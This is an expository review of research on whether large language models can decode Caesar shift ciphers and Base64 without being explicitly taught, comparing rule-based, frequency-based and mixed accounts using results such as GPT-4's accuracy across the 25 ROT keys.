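# Whether pre-training lets language models decode ciphers they were never explicitly taught

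## Ciphers, tokens and what it means not to be taught

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, one small piece at a time, from a very large collection of it. Many of these models can answer questions that a person could not read without a conversion table. For example, the string `V2hhdCBpcyAyICsgMz8=` is the question "What is 2 + 3?" in Base64, a format that lets computers send any kind of data through channels built for plain text. Hartmann (2024), in *LLMs Understand Base64*, gave the string alone to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini and got the right answer. The Base64 form of "What is the capital of Finland?" also worked. Sometimes, however, the model replies in Base64, decodes the question without answering it, or refuses.

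A much older kind of cipher gives the same result. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, gave models a message in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The hidden text was a request to call the writer Christopher if the model could understand it. GPT-5.2 Instant, a DeepSeek model and Gemini 3 Pro all replied with the name.

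Nobody set out to train language models to decode ciphers, so it is not obvious what the ability consists of or where it came from. The models may run a general decoding procedure that works on any message, recall the few ciphers that are common on the web, or use a few clues in the scrambled text to guess a likely sentence. It is also unclear how much of the ability is already there after pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and how much the later stages add.

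### Shift ciphers and Base64

The readable message is the plaintext, and the same message after encoding or encryption is the ciphertext. A shift cipher produces ciphertext by moving every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and starting again at A after Z. The number of places is the key, usually written k, and the cipher with key k goes by the name rot-k. If the letters have numbers from 0 for A to 25 for Z, a plaintext letter p becomes the ciphertext letter

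c = (p + k) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. Decoding runs the other way: p = (c − k) mod 26.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses the ROT13 text "fgnl" as its worked example. Counting from a = 0, the letter f is number 5, and 5 − 13 = −8, which wraps round to 18, the letter s. In the same way, g becomes t, n becomes a, and l becomes y, so the message is "stay". With a key of 3, the classical Caesar cipher, "CAT" becomes "FDW". Only 25 keys change the text, and going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. Because 13 is half of 26, applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, so the same routine encodes and decodes.

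Base64 has no key. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, the internet standard for the format, describes it as a way to store or transfer data in settings that accept only basic text characters. In the usual code for English text, each letter, digit or space takes up one byte, a run of eight zeros and ones. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, 24 bits in all, and cuts them into four groups of six. Six bits can express any number from 0 to 63, and a fixed table gives each number a character: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, then + and /. For the word "Cat" the steps look like this:

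```
letters        C         a         t
byte values    67        97        116
8-bit groups   01000011  01100001  01110100
6-bit groups   010000  110110  000101  110100
values         16      54      5       52
characters     Q       2       F       0
```

In Base64, "Cat" is "Q2F0". Adding a space in front moves every letter along by one byte, so the first group of three bytes is the space, the C and the a: 00100000 01000011 01100001. Split into groups of six, these bits give 8, 4, 13 and 33, which correspond to "IENh" in the Base64 table. That leaves the eight bits of the t. The first six (011101, or 29) give the letter d, and the last two (00), with four zeros added, give 0, the letter A. Two equals signs pad the block to four characters. The result, "IENhdA==", shares no characters with "Q2F0".

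With two characters ahead of it, as in "A Cat", the word takes a third form, spread over the last five characters before the equals sign in "QSBDYXQ=". With three ahead of it, the original "Q2F0" returns, and "My Cat" becomes "TXkgQ2F0". The word therefore has three spellings depending on its alignment, and the characters at its edges can also include bits from neighbouring characters. A person who memorised "Q2F0" as the code for "Cat" would miss it about two times in three. In a shift cipher, by contrast, each letter has the same substitute wherever it appears.

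### Decoding and codebreaking

Base64, Base32 and Base16 are encodings without a key, so anyone who recognises the format can reverse them. Josefsson warns that they hide passwords from view without making them confidential. A shift cipher with a stated key, such as "this is rot-3", is nearly as simple, because the recipient only needs to apply a known rule. Reversing either one counts as decoding.

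In codebreaking, unlike decoding, the solver has to find the key. A shift cipher has only 25 possible keys, so the solver can try them all and keep the result that reads as language. This requires a sense of what ordinary sentences look like, which decoding in principle does not. If the cipher can replace the alphabet with any rearrangement of it, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Solvers of such ciphers have traditionally combined a search through keys with a statistical model of the language that scores each candidate plaintext.

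The opening demonstrations blur the line between decoding a message and finding its key. Sweigart's message did not say which cipher it was in, so strictly, each model had to find the key. But ROT13 is by far the most common shift cipher in online text, and the DeepSeek model's written reasoning went straight to it as the likely candidate. An unlabelled question in Base64 is similar, because the equals sign at the end identifies the format. Recognising a familiar format is much easier than searching for a key. A test of decoding alone works better if it names the cipher and the key.

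### Tokens and the stages of training

Ciphers work on letters or bytes, but language models work on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Before any text reaches the model, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each with a number. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, refers to this. The number for the token "pay" doesn't include the letters p, a or y, so the model has to learn any link between a token and its letters in training.

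Tokenization makes direct decoding, in which the model gives the plaintext at once with no written steps or tools, harder than it looks. To keep the difficulty constant, Prabhakar and colleagues used seven-letter test words that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into two tokens, one of three letters followed by one of four. For example, "paywall" is split into "pay" and "wall". In ROT13 it becomes "cnljnyy", which a tokenizer need not split after the third letter. The model must work out the letters in the tokens of "cnljnyy", shift them, and then produce tokens that spell the result and probably split the word in different places. Base64 turns three characters into four entirely different ones, and Hartmann points out that the tokenizer does none of this conversion, so the model has to do it.

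Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training, adjusts a model's internal weights so that it better predicts each next token in text taken mostly from the web. Everything after that is post-training, which includes instruction tuning on examples of requests and good replies, and reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for correct answers reached through written steps. For example, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a recent open model, was pre-trained on more than 20 trillion tokens from sources including web pages, articles, dialogue and code in 43 programming languages, followed by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (NVIDIA, 2026).

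Hartmann's demonstration probably draws on two separate abilities, turning the string back into English and answering the question in it. Hartmann's best guess is that the second comes from instruction tuning, which makes replying the default response to any request, whatever its language or encoding.

### What "never explicitly taught" means

Pre-training text contains many ciphers. People on internet forums use ROT13 to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers, and tutorials on codes often use shift ciphers with keys of 1 and 3. Web developers embed images in pages as Base64, and e-mail programs send attachments that way. Conversion tables, lessons and code libraries exist for all of these. Josefsson's standard, a public web page, includes the complete Base64 table, the encoding rule, and example pairs such as "foobar" and "Zm9vYmFy".

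Some kinds of exposure to encoded text are more useful than others for learning to decode it. Base64 images, and often encoded forum spoilers, appear with no readable text beside them. A tutorial shows a message next to its encoded form, so a model trained to predict the page does better if it can convert one to the other. Other pages describe the rule in words without giving an example. Nobody arranged this material to teach models decoding, but a model almost certainly encountered it during pre-training.

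Systems built specifically for decipherment are quite different. In *Decipherment as Regression*, Kambhatla, Born and Sarkar (2023) trained a small network of 23 million weights to break homophonic ciphers, which use several symbols for a common letter such as E so that counting symbols doesn't reveal it. They generated about 2 million of these ciphers with random keys from English books and news text. To make ciphers with unrelated alphabets comparable, they rewrote every ciphertext as a string of numbers, with 1 for the first symbol to appear, 2 for the next new one and so on. On test ciphers of up to 400 characters with 30 to 45 symbols, the best version got 0.40 percent of the symbols wrong. On the Zodiac 408 cipher, the error was 1.9 percent.

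This network learned by the same method as a chatbot in pre-training: it predicted the next symbol, first through the ciphertext and then through the plaintext. A taught system therefore differs from an untaught one in its data, not its training method. Somebody assembled the taught system's data for the task, with the right answer after every ciphertext, whereas the untaught system's data happened to be on the web.

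A model was never explicitly taught a cipher if its developers gave it no dataset and no reward built around that cipher. The cipher may still appear many times in the model's training text. ROT13 is common there because forum users write in it, while few people have any reason to write in ROT17. How often a given cipher and key appear in the training text is called the task frequency, and it matters a good deal to the dispute over what models have learned.

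The phrase "never explicitly taught" has become harder to apply to recent models. NVIDIA's pre-training mix includes 196.5 million tokens of synthetic data labelled "algorithmic", which other language models produced. Reasoning training goes further by having models practise ciphers and similar tasks directly. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of more than 100 generators that produce unlimited practice problems, each with an automatic checker. Its tasks include spelling words backwards and counting letters. A Caesar cipher task from the same library is one of the reinforcement learning tasks in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). The training suite in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also has a Caesar cipher stage, with an unknown shift, so the model practises codebreaking and gets credit only for an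 exact match.

These are research projects, and they do not show that GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 was ever trained to solve ciphers. But developers of commercial models seldom publish the lists of tasks they train on, so outsiders cannot rule it out. It is fairly safe to suppose that nobody trained a 2023 chatbot specifically on shift ciphers, but less safe to suppose this of a 2026 one, so the earlier results are better evidence of what pre-training does by itself.

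Some teaching can also happen in the prompt. In their plainest prompt, Prabhakar and colleagues explain that ROT13 moves each letter 13 positions forward and show "fgnl" with its solution before giving the test word. A model that succeeds there has at least applied a rule it was given. This is a weaker achievement than recalling the rule, but the model still needs to have learned the alphabet and the spelling of its tokens in training.

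### What a correct answer may show

A model that returns the right plaintext may have memorized it together with its ciphertext. *Base64Bench*, a test of Base64 skills published on LessWrong, gives the example of a common kind of data file that opens with `{"instance_id":`. In Base64, that text always starts with `eyJpbnN0YW5j`, and a model that has seen the two together often enough can produce one from the other without doing the conversion. "Hello World" is another string a model may well have memorized. This kind of recall fails when the message is new.

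Or the answer may be a likely guess. Here Hartmann's two questions turn out to be less alike than they seem. A model that had recovered only "What is the cap", a stray F and "land" could still answer "Helsinki", because few other sentences fit. The sum is less forgiving. The digit 2 sits in the block "cyAy", and if the last character of that block were a 3 the question would be "What is 7 + 3?", which is just as good a sentence with a different answer. Nothing in the surrounding language helps to choose between them. (It is also a very short and very common kind of question, so it does not exclude recall.)

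A third possibility is that, in direct decoding, the model runs some version of the regrouping or the shift inside the network, where nobody can read the steps. This procedure could make errors. If it got each letter right 95 percent of the time, independently, it would decode a seven-letter word correctly only about 70 percent of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70), and a 30-letter message about 21 percent of the time. Wrong answers are therefore weak evidence against a procedure, and right answers are also weak evidence for one.

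Finally, the model may write the procedure out. In the version of the task that asks for this, Prabhakar and colleagues show the model a numbered list of letter shifts (f to s, g to t, n to a, l to y) and ask it to treat the new word the same way. Each letter then appears separately in the text, so the model no longer has to extract it from a longer token in the same step as the shift. Sweigart's three successes are closer to written-out decoding than to direct decoding, even though two of the models are labeled "instant". GPT-5.2 reasoned for seven seconds before it replied, and DeepSeek for 21.

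Sweigart printed all of DeepSeek's reasoning. The model decodes the first letter by arithmetic. P is the 16th letter, 16 + 13 is 29, and 29 less 26 is 3, which is C. It gives the remaining letters only as pairs, such as N to A and L to Y, and checks the longer words by going through their pairs again. This written procedure got every letter right. But the pairs could have come from a stored ROT13 table as easily as from a shift by 13, and that table would not help decode a ROT14 message.

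## Three accounts of how pre-training could produce decoding

A stored ROT13 table and a shift by 13 decode Sweigart's message identically, and pre-training could have produced either one. Three accounts describe what it does produce. According to the rule account, models learn a general decoding procedure. According to the frequency account, they decode what is common in their training text and fill in the rest with likely language. According to the mixed account, they follow a procedure but make errors, and recall and likelihood also affect the answer.

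### The rule account

In *LLMs Understand Base64*, Hartmann considers web pages that show a message beside its encoded form. Suppose a page gives the question "What is 2 + 3?" with its Base64 string, and the digit 3 is hidden during training. The digit can be worked out only from the encoded string, so a model that can decode predicts the page better than one that can't. A model could reduce its error by memorising every Base64 string on the internet or by learning the conversion. Hartmann thinks the conversion is much simpler, and so expects models to learn it.

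Hartmann's example hides a token in the middle of the page, whereas chatbots learn to predict the next token from the text before it. A page therefore trains decoding if the ciphertext comes first and encoding if the plaintext does. Learning to encode probably reduces prediction error more. A model that knows only which 64 characters Base64 uses has up to 6 bits of prediction error on each one, or up to 114 bits for the 19 characters of the encoded question (leaving out the equals sign). Learning to decode reduces the error less, because an English sentence is already partly predictable. Both directions use the same 64-character table, so practice at encoding may help with decoding, but the skill may not transfer fully.

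The argument also depends on how much storage a rule saves. Hartmann treats learning as a form of compression, in which one rule replaces many stored examples. In Base64, a block of four characters can take 64⁴ = 16,777,216 forms, each standing for 24 bits, so a complete table of blocks would hold about 403 million bits. The rule needs only a table of 64 characters with 6 bits each, 384 bits in all, plus a fixed step that regroups four 6-bit values into three 8-bit bytes.

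*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight, based on training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on random strings that contain no pattern to learn. At that rate, the complete table would fill about 112 million weights and the 64-entry table about 107 weights. The regrouping would need additional weights, but their number doesn't grow with the number of blocks.

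This is a weaker case against tables than it looks, because a model with 8 billion weights could hold the complete table in 1.4 percent of them. It also wouldn't need the complete table, since lower-case letters and the space make only 27³ = 19,683 groups of three, and a table of those would take about 130,000 weights. Tables are unattractive because they would compete for space with everything else the model could store. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-weight model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one part in two thousand. In their experiments, models memorised until they ran out of capacity and only then began to learn reusable patterns.

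For shift ciphers, a rule saves almost no space. All 25 keys together need just 650 letter pairs, so a model would have plenty of room for them. But it lacks examples of rot-17. A rule would help because a model could learn it from pages about ROT13 and rot-3 and then apply it to rot-17.

A model with more than enough capacity to memorise its training examples may still learn the general rule first, if memorising would take longer. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found this in some small transformers trained on modular division, which is related to the modular subtraction that undoes a shift cipher. Larger networks memorised faster, and so tended to memorise first and generalise later. If this carries over to commercial models, which are far larger, it favours memorising when there are few cipher examples. That is far from certain, because commercial models are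 also learning from the rest of the web at the same time.

There is better evidence that next-token prediction can produce a decoding procedure at all. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) trained a transformer on more than 250,000 prompts, each using a substitution cipher with its own random key. There are so many possible keys that the model almost certainly never saw the same one twice. It learned to build up the key from the pairs of ciphertext and plaintext letters in the prompt, and it learned the letter frequencies of English, which helped with letters the prompt had not covered. Unlike this training data, however, web text repeats a few keys.

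The supply of examples is also uncertain, because developers clean web text before training. *Zyda* (2024), which describes an open dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens, lists documents full of "cryptographic strings" among the meaningless text its filters remove. A tutorial with one encoded line would probably pass. The filters also skip the dataset's code portion, where Base64 is common.

### The frequency account

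McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, start from the same training objective and reach a different conclusion. A language model is a statistical system, they argue, so probability should affect its answers even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. Bayes' rule makes the point precisely:

P(plaintext | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | plaintext) × P(plaintext)

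The left side is the probability of a candidate plaintext given the ciphertext, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor, the likelihood, is the probability of the ciphertext if the candidate is correct. The second, the prior, is the probability of the candidate as ordinary language, also called its output probability. When the cipher and key are known, the likelihood is 1 for the correct plaintext and 0 for every other, so the prior should make no difference. But neural networks seldom learn exact zeros, and once a wrong candidate has some likelihood, the prior can make it more probable than the correct plaintext.

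The ciphertext "zrrg zr ng gur qbpx" is ROT13 for "meet me at the dock". Suppose the only other possible decoding is "meet me at the door", and that "door" is ten times as likely in ordinary English, with a prior of 0.010 against 0.001 for "dock". These figures are invented to illustrate how the result depends on how well the model knows the cipher.

| Grasp of the cipher | Likelihood, "dock" | Likelihood, "door" | Final probability, "dock" | Final probability, "door" |
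|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.98 | 0.001 | 99% | 1% |
| Poor | 0.30 | 0.10 | 23% | 77% |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9% | 91% |

If the model has a poor grasp of the cipher, the evidence still favours the right word by three to one, but the prior favours the wrong one by ten to one, so the model chooses the wrong word. If it has no grasp at all, it in effect draws from its prior, and McCoy and colleagues expect it to produce well-known sentences such as famous quotations. Random plaintext is the hardest case. If the message ended in "dxqk", and the prior for "dxqk" were a million times lower than that for "door", the evidence would have to favour "dxqk" by more than a million to one for the model to choose it.

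In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the preprint of the same paper, McCoy and colleagues add that models need not compute a likelihood and a prior. The formula describes the problem a model has to solve, and a model that solves it imperfectly should behave as if it weighed the two.

A model will estimate the likelihood poorly where it has seen few examples. ROT13 is no simpler than ROT12, but McCoy and colleagues estimate that it is over 100 times as common in web text, so a model gets far more practice at it. They expect the probability of the input to matter less. Networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones, whereas a new key requires a harder kind of generalisation.

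*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a broader theory of training that supports the link between practice and skill. In this theory, networks acquire skills in discrete units, starting with those the training text calls for most often. If each key is a separate skill, a model would learn ROT13 early and rot-17 late or never. But if "undo a shift of k places" is a single skill, every page about any shift cipher helps teach it, and a model that learns it can also decode rot-17. Much of the disagreement between the rule and frequency accounts is about whether the keys are separate skills.

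Skills may also depend on one another. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the pre-training of nine open models. Copying appeared first, then many simple string operations, and combined tasks usually came after the tasks they were built from. Decoding a shift cipher combines several skills, so it would probably come late. Like decoding, reversing a string needs access to single letters, and combined tasks that included reversal mostly stayed at zero accuracy through the first trillion tokens.

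Research on small transformers suggests why a model might learn keys separately instead of learning a general method. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mixtures of related tasks, such as predicting draws from urns with different proportions of coloured balls. A model trained on few urns behaved like a predictor that knew only those urns, while one trained on many behaved as if it could estimate the contents of any urn. The paper explains the switch as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) similarly found that a network trained on sequences from a few random processes settled on a memorising solution. Web text has about three common keys, rot-1, rot-3 and ROT13, so if keys are comparable to urns, pre-training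 would do little to favour the general method. The comparison doesn't apply to Base64 in the same way because Base64 has no key.

The same reasoning applies when the model has to find the key, since it may also have a prior over keys. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters fit every shift equally well, but all three models preferred some shifts to others. Google's Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one shift, which the researchers think may reflect the traditional Caesar key of 3. If an unlabelled Caesar message used that shift, a model with this preference could decode it without searching the keys.

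McCoy and colleagues make a weaker claim than the pure frequency account. They say that rare keys and unlikely plaintexts are harder for language models, and they explicitly do not say that models can't handle them. This claim has held up as models have improved. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 to 92 percent, depending on how likely the plaintext was. The claim is also compatible with a model that follows a rule imperfectly.

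### The mixed account

Prabhakar and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the Bayesian argument, take up that possibility. They describe four strategies and the pattern each would leave in a model's accuracy across the 25 keys. Exact rule-following would score 100 percent at every key. Rule-following with a chance of error at each operation would become less accurate as the number of operations grows. Memorisation would give high scores only at common keys, and reliance on probability would give higher scores for likely plaintexts. The mixed account holds that language models combine several of these strategies.

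A model can shift letters in either direction, so key k takes at least min(k, 26 − k) steps per letter. If each step succeeded 99 percent of the time, a model would correctly decode a seven-letter word in rot-3, which takes 21 steps, 81 percent of the time (0.99²¹). The success rate would be 43 percent for rot-12, 40 percent for ROT13, and 93 percent for rot-25.

If difficulty depended only on the number of steps, ROT13 would be the hardest shift cipher, so unusually high accuracy on it is a sign of recall. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that a model may have two ways to decode ROT13, by working through the steps and by recalling the plaintext directly from the ciphertext. Recall could still produce the right answer when a step goes wrong. For a rare key, the model would have only the steps.

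This account was developed for written-out decoding, where a model still has to work out each letter's shift internally. It is less certain for direct decoding, because a network may not count along the alphabet one place at a time. Rot-12 would be no harder than rot-2 for a network that subtracted the key in a single operation.

### Where the predictions differ

The table gives each account in its pure form, which is more extreme than most of its supporters would defend.

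| Test | Rule account | Frequency account | Mixed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare keys, with the key stated | As accurate as common keys | Near zero, with fluent but wrong answers | Lower as k approaches 13 from either side, with extra accuracy at common keys, above all 13 |
| Random plaintext | No loss | Large loss even in a common cipher, as answers drift towards real words | Some loss, larger where the steps are less reliable |
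| Longer messages | No loss | Fewer exact matches, though familiar phrases survive | Steady fall in exact matches with each added letter |
| Ciphers absent from the web, with the rule stated | Success if the procedure is general enough to take a new rule | Failure | Partial success, worse when the rule needs more operations |
| Written-out steps | Little change, because direct decoding is already exact | Gain mainly where the individual steps are common in training text | Large gain, with weaker effects of key and likelihood remaining |

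Message length is a poor way to separate the accounts. A rule account that allows even a small error per letter also predicts fewer exact matches in longer messages, which makes it hard to distinguish from the mixed account. Gains from writing out the steps don't separate the accounts well either, because the frequency and mixed accounts can both explain them. Any differences in accuracy that remain between common and rare keys, or between likely and unlikely plaintexts, are more informative than the gain.

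Rare keys and random plaintext are more useful, especially in combination. A model decoding ordinary English in rot-17 can't rely on a memorised table, but it can still guess. With random letters in ROT13, guessing is useless, but a table of 26 letter pairs still works. Neither shortcut works for random letters in rot-17, so a model that decodes them reliably must be applying some procedure. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a noisy procedure could fail too.

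Rot-25 and ROT13 help to separate the effect of practice from that of difficulty. Rot-1 and rot-3 are both common and easy, so success with them fits every account. Rot-25 is rare but only one step from the plaintext, so the mixed account predicts high accuracy and the frequency account predicts low accuracy. ROT13 is common but the furthest from the plaintext, so the frequency account predicts the highest accuracy there, while a noisy procedure without recall would have its lowest.

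Ciphers that are absent from the web test whether a model has a general ability to decode. Failure on a newly invented cipher would count against that ability, but the model could still have an exact procedure for Base64 that works on any message.

Different accounts may also hold for different ciphers in the same model. For Base64, a single rule covers every example on the web and replaces a table of millions of blocks, which favours learning a procedure. For ROT13, a table of 26 pairs is enough, and there are plenty of examples to learn it from. For ROT17, there may be too few examples to learn a table, so a model without a general shift rule would have to guess.

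## Shift ciphers, common keys and likely sentences

Shift ciphers are useful for comparing the three accounts because all 25 use the same alphabet and operation, so a researcher can change the key or the message and keep everything else fixed.

McCoy and colleagues made these comparisons in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time. Newer models score much higher, so the figures are out of date, but few later tests of direct decoding compare the effects of frequency and difficulty as clearly.

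### Twenty-five keys

The researchers took 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, encoded them with every shift from 1 to 25, and asked the models to decode them. The prompt named the shift and gave one English sentence with its encoded form, so the models did not have to find the key. It did not ask the models to write out their steps. The score was exact-match accuracy, the share of messages a model decoded with every character correct.

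To estimate how common each key is, they searched C4, a large public collection of web text, for phrases such as "Caesar cipher", "shift cipher", "rot13" and "the next letter in the alphabet", and checked the matches by hand. They discarded pages about a gene called ROT2 and a number-encoding scheme called rot-5, and counted each remaining document once. Rot-1, rot-3 and ROT13 were the most common. From this count, they estimated that ROT13 is over 100 times as common as rot-12 and about 60 times as common as rot-2.

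These are counts of pages that mention a cipher, whether or not they contain any encoded text. McCoy and colleagues also searched for encoded words, but many of these appear on the web for other reasons. For example, "stop" in rot-25 is "rsno", an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. The counts also assume that C4 resembles the training text of the GPT models, which OpenAI has not published. They are too rough for fine comparisons, such as between rot-5 and rot-7, but a ratio of 60 or 100 would still be large even if the counts were well off.

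GPT-4 did well on the three common keys and failed on the other 22. The table lists its scores, the frequency of some of the keys, and the number of places each letter has to move in the shorter direction.

| Key | Frequency in C4 | Places per letter | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rot-1 | common | 1 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| rot-2 | rare | 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| rot-3 | common | 3 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
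| rot-12 | rare | 12 | below 0.03 | 0.00 |
| ROT13 | most common | 13 | about 0.5 | 0.21 |
| rot-25 | rare | 1 | below 0.03 | 0.00 |

### Frequency against difficulty

The most useful comparison is between ROT13 and rot-2. GPT-4 decoded about 50 sentences in ROT13 and 2 in rot-2, although a person counting along the alphabet would find rot-2 much easier, because each letter moves two places instead of 13. This result fits an explanation based on how common each key is better than one based on difficulty. GPT-4 also did well on rot-1 and rot-3, so an explanation based on the size of the shift would have to make two places harder than both one and three.

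Rot-3 is both common and easy, so a model's score on it can't show whether performance depends on a key's frequency or its difficulty. Rot-9 is rarer, but it also moves each letter three times as far, so a lower score on rot-9 would fit either explanation equally well. This weakness affects several later studies that start from the classical Caesar cipher and work upwards.

If GPT-4 had been stepping through the alphabet and sometimes making mistakes, it should have decoded rot-25 about as well as rot-1, but it scored below 3 percent on rot-25. The frequency account therefore fits GPT-4's direct decoding better than the mixed account does.

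ROT13 may also be easier for a reason other than frequency. The same shift encodes and decodes, so a model that moves the letters in the wrong direction still gets the right answer, and every example of encoding is also an example of decoding. This cannot explain the success on rot-1 and rot-3, where direction matters.

Frequency does not explain everything either, because GPT-4 did worse on ROT13 than on rot-1 and rot-3, even though ROT13 is by far the most common shift cipher in C4. The difference of six sentences in 100 between rot-1 and rot-3 could easily be chance, but the gap between them and ROT13 is too large for that. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix from C4 of forum posts, where ROT13 is more common, and texts that explain ciphers, where rot-1 and rot-3 are more common. Or distance may matter after all once a key is familiar, since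 the scores fall as the shift grows from 1 to 3 to 13.

### Near misses and famous quotations

Exact-match accuracy can make a small difference in skill look large, because one wrong letter makes the whole message count as wrong. On the 38-letter test sentence "But this time, there may also be another reason", 99.3 percent accuracy per letter would give 77 percent exact matches, and 90 percent would give only 2 percent. So GPT-4's scores of 0.76 and 0.02 could in principle come from one general procedure that makes somewhat more errors on unfamiliar keys.

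The wrong answers show that this is not what happened, at least for some keys. McCoy and colleagues measured the edit distance between each answer and the correct plaintext, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The average was 3.4 on ROT13, so even the failures were close, but 68.4 on rot-10. A model that got one letter in ten wrong would be about four edits away on the 38-letter sentence and about eight away on an 83-letter sentence.

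Many of the rot-10 answers were well-known sayings. For a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper, GPT-4 returned the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Another answer was the line about the quick brown fox, with a sheep added in the background. A third was a motivational saying about excellence being a habit. It begins with "We are", as the correct plaintext did, so GPT-4 may have decoded two short words and then continued from memory. The other two answers have almost nothing in common with their messages, which is what the Bayesian analysis predicts for a model with no grasp of the cipher.

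Errors on rot-2 were milder. For "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time", GPT-4 gave "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". It got seven of the 11 words right, all short and common, and the wrong words are roughly the right length. GPT-4 therefore got a good deal of information from the rot-2 ciphertext, although its exact-match score was almost as low as for keys where it got nearly none.

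"Decryption" is also a strange mistake for a system that favours likely English, because "decision" is far more common. McCoy and colleagues attribute it to the prompt, which mentioned ciphers and decoding. Other rot-2 answers had a "code breaker" in place of a city council and a cipher in place of a donor. In these cases the relevant prior is a sentence's probability after that particular prompt, which can differ a good deal from its probability in ordinary text.

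### Likely and unlikely sentences

To test whether the likelihood of the message matters, the researchers kept the key at 13 and varied the plaintext. The likely sentences were the 100 from Global Voices. They made a less likely set by having another language model replace some words with unexpected ones of the same length. They then shuffled the words of these sentences, leaving the first and last in place, to make a third, very unlikely set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The ciphertexts were about equally improbable in all three sets, so only the plaintexts differed in likelihood.

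GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the likely sentences and 13 percent of the shuffled ones. A shift cipher encodes each letter separately, so word order makes no difference to a model that applies the rule exactly. It also makes no difference to a model that looks up each letter in a stored ROT13 table, or each word in a stored list of encoded words. The drop is therefore evidence that GPT-4 did none of these without error. But nobody could guess a sentence like the one about the jungle of dogs, and GPT-4 decoded 13 of this kind perfectly. It had learned to map ROT13 letters to English ones, but unreliably, and likely language made up for many of its errors.

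GPT-4's encoding results also suggest that it relies on likely language when decoding. It correctly encoded only 21 percent of the likely sentences in ROT13 and 11 percent of the unlikely ones, although the letter table is the same in both directions. Predicting the next token gives a model at least as much reason to learn encoding as decoding. But encoded text is always gibberish, so the model cannot use likely wording to correct an uncertain letter.

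In a more targeted experiment, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each likely sentence to another that was still grammatical but out of place, and no more than two edits from the original. If the models lean towards likely text, they should change the word back when decoding. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both restored the expected word more often than they gave the correct one. For example, a bridge "of their owl" became a bridge "of their own", "otters" became "others", and "chanted" became "changed".

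In ROT13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja", so a single misread letter could produce that error. Other corrections are harder to explain this way. GPT-4 turned "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility", and "monument" into "moment", losing two letters each time. Decoding letter by letter could get some letters wrong but would not normally drop any, so these errors probably arise where the model chooses whole words or tokens.

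These errors may not come from decoding. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier work in which models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected it. GPT-4 could therefore have decoded "owl" correctly inside the network and still written "own". The experiment shows that likelihood affects the answer, but not at what stage.

### Nonsense words and contamination

Shuffled sentences still consist of English words. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, also removed that help by using made-up words. They were studying contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. Test makers often respond by adding new questions after a model's training ends, but outsiders cannot tell whether the developer later trained the model on them.

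Musawi and Lu propose a different kind of test, which they call contamination resistant. Such a test should measure clearly defined abilities, and its questions should change over time so that having seen old ones gives no advantage. The abilities it measures and its difficulty should stay the same, and new questions should take very little work to produce. Musawi and Lu argue that the Caesar cipher meets all four conditions, because a short program can encode an unlimited supply of new messages while the task stays the same.

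Their test has 25 short English phrases, such as "good deeds bring joy", and 25 strings of nonsense words, such as "olksad twuqwej". They encoded each with shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. They tested GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen2.5, and ran the reasoning model QwQ-32B in a smaller set of trials. Every prompt stated the shift. The "open" prompt let the model choose the form of its answer. The other three prompts asked for the answer alone, a table of letter pairs followed by the answer, and a Python function followed by the answer.

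With the open prompt, GPT-4o wrote out the shift of every letter when decoding, so its scores describe written-out decoding, whereas the GPT-4 tests of 2023 measured direct answers. Without any worked examples in the prompt, it got the following shares of the messages exactly right:

| Shift | English phrases | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

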